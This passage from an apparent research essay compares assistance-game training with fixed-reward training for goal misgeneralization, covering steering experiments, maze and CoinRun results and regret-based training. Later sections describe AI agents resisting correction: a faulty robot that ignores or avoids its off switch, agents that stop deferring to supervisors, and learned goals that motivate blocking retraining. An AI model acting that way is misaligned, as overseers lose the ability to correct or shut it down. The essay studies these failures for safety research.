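Suppose one neuron contains a signal plus some noise, and a second contains only the same noise. The best probe subtracts the second from the first, which cancels the noise. But the signal is entirely in the first neuron, so someone who wants to change the signal should change only that neuron. Steering along the probe's direction would change both neurons and might disturb something unrelated.

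Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, measured how much this matters. They compared a range of directions given by

w_λ ∝ (Σ + λI)^(−1) Δμ

Δμ is the difference between the average activations of two groups of examples, such as true and false answers. Σ describes how the activations vary together within each group, and I is the identity matrix. When λ is small, the direction corrects for shared noise, as the best probe did in the two-neuron example. When λ is very large, the correction disappears, leaving only Δμ. To make the comparison fair, Sadeghi and Becker adjusted the strength of each push so that all pushes disturbed the model's predictions on unrelated text equally.

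In tests on three models with 8 to 12 billion parameters, the best probes for truthfulness and sentiment had an AUROC of 0.96 to 0.98, but the best steering directions always lay closer to the plain difference. Pushing along the best probe's direction changed the models' preference for true answers only 21 to 64 percent as much as pushing along the plain difference did. For sentiment, the two had about the same effect.

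So the network may still use the information even if steering along a probe's direction has no effect. A positive result also needs a control, as another of their experiments shows. They steered the models towards "unknown" on 4,000 factual questions and looked at two groups of wrong answers. An error counted as confident if the model repeated it in at least four of five further attempts, and as uncertain if the model repeated it in at most two and gave no correct answer in any of the five.

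| Model | More abstentions on uncertain errors (points) | More abstentions on confident errors (points) | More abstentions on uncertain errors, random direction (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3.1-8B | 44 | 5 | 7 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 30 | 4 | 9 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 18 | 2 | 1 |

The chosen direction had a far larger effect than a random one. But random directions also affected uncertain errors more than confident ones, so part of the pattern arises because uncertain answers are easier to change. The chosen direction may also have more to do with abstaining than with a lack of knowledge, because the model had abstained on its own in 68 to 92 percent of the examples that defined "unknown".

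### Changing the belief while the input stays the same

Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) came closer to a causal test in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, which studied a model's confidence in its own answers. They gave 500 multiple-choice questions, each with an extra option to abstain, to Gemma 3 27B. The model abstained on 66.5 percent of the questions when they steered it strongly towards low confidence and on 7.0 percent when they steered it strongly towards high confidence. They attribute 67 percent of the effect to a shift in confidence and 26 percent to a change in how readily Gemma abstained at a given level of confidence.

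Some of this result comes from the method itself. To find the steering direction, Kumaran and colleagues ranked questions by Gemma's confidence in its best answer minus its confidence in abstaining. The direction therefore included a tendency to abstain, and so did their measure of the shift in confidence. Steering along that direction would probably have changed the abstention rate even if Gemma did not base its choice to abstain on how likely its answer was to be right.

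In another experiment, they told four models to seek advice from an all-knowing model whenever their confidence fell below a stated threshold, which ranged from 0 to 100 percent. Both the threshold and a model's own confidence, measured beforehand when it could not abstain, strongly predicted which questions it referred. Gemma barely responded to the threshold at first, so the researchers tried 20 rewordings of the instruction and chose one that worked. This looks more like deference driven by uncertainty than anything in the studies of ambiguity.

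It still differs from asking a user about a goal, because the confidence concerned facts and the prompt supplied the threshold. An assistant has to work out its own threshold from the burden of asking and the harm a mistake would do. The models that You et al. tested did this poorly.

A decisive experiment would change an assistant's belief about the user's goal without changing a word of the conversation. If the conversation changed, its cues would change too, and either could explain the result. With the two Sams, it could run like this:

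1. Train an assistant on the assistance-game reward, varying the hints, the price of a question and how often each Sam receives files.
2. Train a probe to read the probability of each Sam from the activations, and compare it with the answer from Bayes' rule.
3. Take a conversation in which Sam in accounts has a probability of 0.95. Replace the part of the activations that carries the belief with the same part from a conversation in which the probability is 0.6.
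4. Let the assistant continue, and find the price at which it stops asking.

As before, the assistant should ask only when the price is below 2(1 − p), where p is the probability of the likelier Sam. The replacement should therefore raise the price at which it stops asking from 0.1 to 0.8. A general doubt signal that ignored prices would make different predictions:

| Change inside the network | Price of a question | Prediction if a belief drives asking | Prediction if a general doubt signal drives asking |
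|---|---|---|---|
| Sam in accounts goes from 0.95 to 0.6 | 0.2 | Asks | Asks |
| Sam in accounts goes from 0.95 to 0.6 | 1.0 | Sends to accounts | Asks |
| The 0.95 moves from Sam in accounts to Sam in sales | 0.2 | Sends to sales | Sends to accounts |

Only the last two rows can distinguish between the explanations. In the first row, any change that made the assistant more hesitant would lead it to ask the predicted question. More frequent abstention is hard to treat as evidence of a belief for the same reason.

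The experiment would need some of the controls from the steering studies. A random change that disturbed the network equally should not have the same effect. The replacement activations should come from several conversations that reach 0.6 in different ways, or the researcher might transfer traces of a particular word, such as "hmm", along with the belief. If replacing the activations had no effect, a later layer might have recomputed the belief from the text, so the researcher would have to repeat the change at several layers before concluding that the belief had no effect.

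No one seems to have done this with an assistant trained on an assistance-game reward. AssistanceZero would be poorly suited to the experiment, because it can't ask questions and has little reason to wait. Khebour and Krishnaswamy's simulated shop would suit it better, because the assistant there is penalized for asking questions and it is easy to compute which items the customer might still mean.

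## Is misgeneralization more or less likely than with a fixed reward?

No published experiment seems to have compared how two identical networks misgeneralize when one is trained on a fixed goal and the other on a hidden, changing goal. Indirect evidence suggests that an assistant trained on changing goals is less likely to fixate on one object or place, but it also has more to learn and so more ways to go wrong. Its mistakes about the goal are easier to correct if it learned to accept correction from people unlike the one it trained with.

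An exact comparison would keep the environment, network, training method and number of training steps the same. For the fixed-goal agent, θ equals θ₀ in every episode, so the reward is always R(s, a^H, a^R; θ₀). For the assistant, the training program draws a new θ from P_0 each episode and shows it only to the human. A fixed reward is therefore an assistance game in which one goal has a probability of 1, so an agent that plays it perfectly has nothing to learn from the human about the goal.

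Unlike a fixed goal, the assistant's goal changes and is hidden from it. Comparing the assistant with an agent that can see its changing goal would separate the effects of these two differences. Most reasons to expect fewer errors from the assistant concern the variety of goals, which this agent would also get, while most reasons to expect more errors concern the goal being hidden.

A fair test should compare the agents on people who want θ₀, the goal that the fixed reward specifies. If the fixed-goal agent was rewarded only for building walls, it will build a wall even for a customer who wants a tower. That failure happens because its developers chose the wrong reward for the job, so it shouldn't count as misgeneralization.

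### Why changing goals might help

*Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents* (2023) defines a "training-compatible goal set", which contains every reward function under which all of the agent's actions in training were optimal. For the CoinRun agent, the set includes a reward for reaching the coin and a reward for reaching the end of the level. Training on more goals can shrink this set.

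Varying θ removes wrong goals tied to one object or place, but not those tied to the simulated human's habits. Suppose a wrong goal calls for the right behaviour under 90 percent of the possible values of θ. The chance that 50 independently drawn values all fail to expose it is 0.9^50, or about 1 in 200. "Build a wall" would soon be ruled out, but "win the human's praise" might fit every θ, and then drawing more values would never remove it.

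Experiments on prediction problems support the idea that more varied training can lead a model to learn a general method instead of memorizing answers. *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression* (2023) trained transformers to infer a numerical rule from examples. Transformers trained on up to about 64 different rules did as well as a Bayesian predictor that knew the training rules, but could not handle new ones. Training on many more rules made them able to handle new rules, and in small transformers this shift happened at roughly 2,900 rules. *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* (2025) found the same shift consistently across its settings.

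The range of the training rules matters as well as their number. In *When can in-context learning generalize out of task distribution?* (2025), each rule corresponded to a direction in space. Transformers could handle rules pointing opposite to the central training direction only if the training directions spread to about 120 degrees from it. By analogy, training on thousands of houses in one style might not prepare an assistant for houses in another.

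The transformers that solved new problems no longer behaved like exact Bayesians who consider only the training problems possible. That could help with goals that never came up in training, which such a Bayesian would rule out. But none of these experiments used rewards or people, so they can't show how often an assistant would generalize this well.

### Why hidden goals might hurt

The assistant has to learn whom to serve, how to read that person's behaviour and when to ask, and it can learn any of these wrongly. If it meets only one simulated human at a time during training, "serve whoever is nearest" and "serve whoever spoke last" both earn full reward. In an office with a manager and a visitor, the two rules can pick different people. The agent that followed a misleading partner around the coloured spheres made an error of this kind, even though its reward never depended on the partner.

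These errors could cancel out the benefit of variety. Suppose fixed-goal training produces a wrong goal in 20 percent of runs, and changing goals reduce that to 5 percent. If the assistant also has an independent 10 percent chance of getting each of its three extra lessons wrong, it learns everything correctly in only 0.95 × 0.9³, or 69 percent, of runs, compared with 80 percent for the fixed-goal agent. The chance of error on each lesson would have to be below about 6 percent for the assistant to do better.

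I made these rates up, and the real ones may be lower. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) points out that today's agents earn high reward by learning to respond to the relevant features of a situation, so they handle many new situations reliably, though not perfectly.

There is some evidence that parts of the same network can misgeneralize in different ways. The CoinRun agent had a policy and a critic, which estimated future reward. Langosco and colleagues found that the critic's estimates were highest at the end of the level and that a visible coin made no discernible difference to them. Yet when the end wall was permeable, the policy kept running through it, past the point the critic rated highest, so the two had learned different proxies for the coin.

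The assistant's reward is also noisier, as the Minecraft experiments showed, and noise makes a slightly wrong policy harder for training to eliminate. In the example of sending a file to one of two Sams, the cue-follower averaged only 0.025 less reward than the belief-tracker. Reducing the standard error to the size of that gap takes 100 requests if the rewards have a standard deviation of 0.25, and 1,600 if it is 1.

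Learning when to use a tool poses a similar problem to learning when to ask. *Spurious Tool Use* (2026) describes language models that learned through reward to call a tool in response to superficial cues in the prompt. The habit largely disappeared when the correlation between cue and task fell below about 80 percent. "Hmm" matched the ambiguity in 95 percent of the file requests, so an assistant might well learn to rely on it. Adding a reward for using the tool only when necessary removed the habit without making the models worse at their tasks. But models that got better at using a tool also seemed to become more prone to such habits, so a more capable assistant may not be safer in this respect.

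### What happens when the coin moves

Fixed-goal agents can learn the right goal if their training includes enough situations where the right and wrong goals require different actions. When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at random in 2 percent of the training levels, the CoinRun agent became much more likely to go for the coin, and randomizing its position in more levels helped further.

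Abdel Sadek and colleagues looked for the same turning point in three maze games. The table gives the approximate share of separating levels at which ordinary training stopped producing the wrong goal.

| Game | Intended goal | Wrong goal | Share of separating levels needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheese in the corner | Reach the cheese | Reach the top left corner | 10% |
| Cheese on a dish | Reach the cheese | Reach the dish | 1% |
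| Keys and chests | Open chests | Collect keys | 10% |

In all of these games, varying the situations was enough to correct a wrong goal, even though the reward never changed. Conversely, changing θ might not help if some other regularity stayed in place. An assistant that always finds the human's target in the same corner could learn to go to that corner, whatever the human wants.

Agents can also keep relying on a regularity despite a good deal of variation. In another maze, Langosco and colleagues placed the cheese at random within a region in the upper right, and enlarged the region from one experiment to the next. Agents kept using location as a guide until the region was quite large, even though location alone no longer led them to the cheese.

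An agent can learn the wrong goal even when the training rewards distinguish it from the right one. Shah and colleagues trained an agent to collect apples while monsters chased it. The agent gained 1 point for each apple and lost 1 for each collision with a monster. It could also pick up shields, which earned no points but destroyed the next monster to hit it. Training episodes lasted 25 steps, and monsters were a threat throughout. In tests of 200 steps, the agent often destroyed all the monsters and then kept collecting shields it no longer needed. An assistant trained only on short jobs could similarly keep asking questions long after the answers had stopped being useful.

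### Training on the worst case

Developers can look for the revealing situations instead of waiting for them to turn up. The regret of a policy in a given situation is the best possible return there minus the return the policy gets. Ordinary training in effect reduces average regret, while regret-based training looks for the policy with

min over policies of (max over situations of regret)

In the file example, the cue-follower has little regret on average relative to the belief-tracker, but its regret is 0.8 when there are two Sams and nobody says "hmm". A training program that searched for high regret would keep returning to that request until the policy changed.

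Abdel Sadek and colleagues proved that if a policy comes within ε of the lowest achievable worst-case regret, it also comes within ε of the best return on any mixture of situations in the set being searched. A policy that pursues a proxy goal and does badly in some of those situations therefore can't meet this condition, however rare those situations are. The theorem doesn't cover situations outside the set.

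In practice, regret-based training needed fewer revealing levels but did not always work. Every version tested learned to reach the cheese in the corner maze when only 1 percent of levels had the cheese elsewhere. The best version created new levels by editing existing ones and was given the highest possible score on each. It performed well in all three games at every share of revealing levels tested above zero, down to 1 in 100,000. But when the same method had to estimate the highest score from the agent's own attempts, it did worse than ordinary training in the keys and chests game. The agent seldom did well by chance on the revealing levels, so the program underestimated how much reward the agent was missing.

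The agents in these experiments could see the whole maze, but an assistance game adds the difficulty that the assistant may not know what the user wants. Suppose the program measures regret in the file example against someone who knows which Sam the user means and so always earns 1. The belief-tracker's worst regret is 0.2, when it has to ask. An assistant that asks before every request also has a worst regret of 0.2, so the method would rate them equally, although the belief-tracker averages 0.90 and the assistant that always asks averages 0.80.

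Measuring regret against the best assistant that does not know θ would solve this problem. The belief-tracker's regret would be 0, and the needless questions would show up as regret. For games with hidden information, Abdel Sadek and colleagues give a modified guarantee that allows for regret no policy can avoid.

Assistance games have one advantage here, because the method requires a reliable reward in the rare situations and a simulation with access to θ can supply one. The simulation could remove the "hmm", add a second person or make the human slower to reply, and still score the assistant correctly.

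### Keeping two goals open

Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) gave a fixed-goal agent in *CoinRun* something like uncertainty about its reward. After normal training with the coin on the right, the agent explored 50 levels without reward, with the coin in random places. Their algorithm compared these new scenes with the rewarded ones and constructed two candidate rewards, one for reaching the right-hand end and one for getting the coin.

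One version of the agent then maximized the average of the two candidate rewards. Another showed a person an image of success under each candidate, asked which was correct, and trained for 100,000 more steps on the reward the person chose. The table shows how often each agent got the coin in new levels.

| Agent | Coin reached (%) |
|---|---|
| Simple rule of always moving right | 55.5 |
| Ordinary trained agent | 59.1 |
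| Agent that maximized the average of two rewards | 65.4 |
| Agent that asked which reward was correct | 71.7 |

The coin usually lies on the way, so even the simple rule reaches it more than half the time. The ordinary agent scored 3.6 points above that baseline, and the agent that asked scored 16.2 points above it.

This experiment is close to a small assistance game in which θ has two possible values and a single question settles which is correct. Agents that kept both goals open did better even before the question was answered. However, the uncertainty came from an algorithm designed to produce alternatives, so the experiment doesn't show that an assistance-game reward would produce it. The agents that did better also had extra experience of levels with moved coins, which may explain some of their advantage.

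### How often, and how hard to fix

A higher rate of errors can do less harm if people can correct them. Suppose a fixed-goal agent pursues the wrong goal in 10 percent of jobs, at a loss of 10 each time, and customers have no way to redirect it. The average loss is 1 per job. An assistant that goes wrong in 20 percent of jobs, but accepts correction 90 percent of the time and then loses only 1, has an average loss of

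0.2 × (0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 10) = 0.38

If the assistant accepts only 30 percent of corrections, the average loss rises to 1.46. With these numbers, the assistant is the better choice as long as it accepts more than about 56 percent of corrections.

The Minecraft assistant lowered its walls after a player broke one block, so correction can work during use. The usual CoinRun agent, by contrast, has no input through which a player could tell it about the coin. When Trinh and colleagues let it ask for help, it mostly asked after running past the coin, so even an agent that can be corrected may not be corrected in time.

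A wrong rule for interpreting people affects every job the assistant does, whereas a wrong guess about θ affects only one, and the rule also affects how the assistant responds to correction. Suppose an assistant is 95 percent sure that a customer wants a wall, and she tells it to stop. If it expects people to object 5 percent of the time when it is right and 90 percent of the time when it is wrong, its confidence falls to 51 percent. Now suppose its simulated humans complained a lot, so it learned to expect objections 50 percent of the time when it is right and 60 percent when it is wrong. Its confidence falls only to 94 percent, and it keeps building.

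An assistant can even know θ exactly and still ignore a correction. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) describes a game in which θ is equally likely to be 0 or 1. A risky action is worth 2 to the human if θ is 0 and −50 if θ is 1, while a safe action is worth 1. In 10 percent of games, a sign error makes the robot value the risky action at 54 when θ is 1. The faulty robot prefers the risky action whether θ is 0 or 1, so nothing the human tells it about θ can change its choice.

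Adding an off switch that the robot may ignore doesn't help, because the robot calculates that shutting down would lose reward. The faulty games in which θ is 1 contribute 0.05 × (−50) = −2.5 to the average. No other game is worth more than 2, so the average is negative whatever the human does.

If the robot must obey the switch, the human can average 0.9. But Carey also shows that a faulty robot will avoid the situation where the switch works if it can. The sign error in this game is a programmer's mistake, though a network could end up with the same fault by learning to treat a sharp "stop" as encouragement.

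Some failures of correction don't require any misgeneralization. *Human Control* (2023) proves that an ideal assistant follows shutdown requests under several conditions, including that the human never makes a needless request and that the assistant knows what the human has observed. As the off-switch game predicts, simulated agents in *On Corrigibility and Alignment in Multi Agent Games* (2025) stopped deferring to an imperfectly rational supervisor as they became certain of the goal. An assistant with a wrong rule for interpreting people could become certain too early, and of the wrong goal.

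Developers can still retrain either kind of agent from outside, though this may be hard. Hudson (2025) notes in *Corrigibility Transformation* that many partly learned goals give an AI a reason to prevent further changes to its goal. An agent with a fixed wrong goal would have that reason from the start. Hudson proposes having the agent pursue the reward it predicts it would get if it could prevent updates without giving anything up, so that preventing them gains it nothing. With this change, agents in small grid worlds accepted correction, as did language models given the scheme in a prompt.

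Variety in training may also affect how well retraining works. In *Task diversity produces systematic transfer but inhibits continual reinforcement learning* (2026), a little variety helped agents learn from later sets of tasks, but a lot hindered them. An assistant trained on thousands of goals might therefore need less retraining but be harder to retrain.

### Goals left over from earlier training

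So far the comparison has assumed that both agents are trained from scratch. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) studied agents that had already been trained on another goal. They first trained twelve agents, each with one goal, to reach an object in a small maze, such as a red cross or a blue diamond. They then trained copies of these agents on a second goal, which produced another 96 agents. Each stage lasted 3 million steps.

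For the tests, Brown and Young put two objects in each maze and recorded which one the agent reached first. They used 24 objects, some with colours or shapes that never appeared in training, which gave 276 possible pairs. They ran every agent 100 times on each pair.

The agents turned out to have fairly consistent preferences, although their training had never asked them to choose between two rewarded objects. Brown and Young gave each object a score for each agent, with the probability of choosing A over B depending only on the difference between their scores. Scores fitted to three quarters of the pairs predicted the agent's more frequent choice in 89.7 percent of the remaining pairs. (This figure leaves out near-ties and comes from a larger set of about 298 agents, some of which had trained with a distracting object in the maze.)

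Shape usually attracted the agents more than colour did, and black, the colour of the walls, attracted them least. An agent trained to reach red crosses mainly went for crosses, while one trained to reach red diamonds mainly went for red things. But in a maze used by Langosco and colleagues, an agent trained to reach a yellow line chose a yellow gem over a red line 89 percent of the time.

Old goals also persisted. An agent that learned to reach blue diamonds and then red crosses still strongly preferred blue things and diamonds. When the old and new goals shared a feature, that feature gained value and the new feature gained less than it otherwise would have.

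Brown and Young explain this with a simple model in which an object's value is the sum of the values of its features. Training raises the value of the goal object to a target level and divides the increase among its features. Suppose that the target is 1, that all features attract equally, and that all values start at 0:

| Training | Red | Blue | Diamond | Cross |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red cross only | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
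| Blue diamond, then red cross | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Red diamond, then red cross | 0.75 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.25 |

In the last row, a red cross is already worth 0.5 when the second stage begins, because it is red. Training adds only another 0.5, which it splits between red and cross. Diamonds end up worth more than crosses, even though crosses were the most recent goal.

The full model lets some features attract the agent more strongly than others and lets training on one feature affect others. Its average prediction error was 0.151, compared with 0.204 for a version that ignored the first stage of training and 0.368 for guessing. A version that ignored the order of the stages did almost as well as the full model, at 0.153, so what an agent had learned to pursue evidently mattered much more than when it had learned it.

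An assistant trained first on other tasks might inherit goals in the same way. Suppose a language model is first rewarded for complete, confident answers, and later for complete answers that also fit the user's hidden goal. Both stages reward completeness, so the model could learn to value it at the expense of fitting the goal, as happened with red and the cross. The assistant might then answer the wrong question thoroughly instead of asking what the user meant.

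This inference extrapolates a long way from the maze agents, which were small networks with visible goals and which Brown and Young trained only once each. The same inheritance would also affect a model later trained on a fixed reward. I expect the effect to be worse for the assistant, because a goal it must infer is probably less salient than one it can see.

### A direct comparison

In the nearest published comparison, Laidlaw and colleagues tested three ways of training an assistant to help people build houses in Minecraft: the assistance game, pretraining, which resembles autocomplete, and fine-tuning on examples of good assistance. The assistance-game version did best on every measure and built 26 percent of the house itself. But people's goals were hidden from all three assistants, so the result does not show whether a hidden goal makes misgeneralization more likely.

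Brown and Young's mazes would suit a direct test. A simulated person would walk towards the object they want, and the agent could ask for its colour or shape at a small penalty. Researchers would train three kinds of agent:

- one whose person always wants the red cross;
- one whose person wants a different object in each episode, with a picture of the object shown to the agent;
- one whose person wants a different object in each episode, with no picture.

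All three agents would have the same network, mazes and number of training steps, and the researchers would repeat each run from many random starting points. They should also compare the agents at equal training scores, because the agent without a picture has the hardest task. If it had learned less than the others, its failures would be incompetence rather than misgeneralization.

In training, the wanted object would nearly always lie in one corner, and the person would nearly always walk straight to it. The researchers would vary the share of exceptions from 0 to 10 percent. In the tests, the person would always want the red cross, but it would lie elsewhere, or the person would wander or hesitate first. If the agent chose wrongly, the person would object, sometimes in a way that never occurred in training.

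The researchers should record how often each agent competently goes to the wrong place, how much loss this causes, and how often an objection corrects it. To judge the losses, they could use a threshold from *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance*, which counts an agent as harmful only if people would have done better without it.

If changing goals protect against misgeneralization, both agents with changing goals should need fewer exceptions than the fixed-goal agent before they stop heading for the corner. If hiding the goal creates new errors, the agent without a picture should do worse than the agent with one when the person wanders. Testing the agent without a picture on objections it didn't encounter in training would show whether it is still easier to correct.

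Danesh and colleagues have built test environments where agents can ask simulated experts for help, and researchers could use these to extend the experiment beyond mazes. The agents in those environments train without an expert, so researchers would have to add one to the training.
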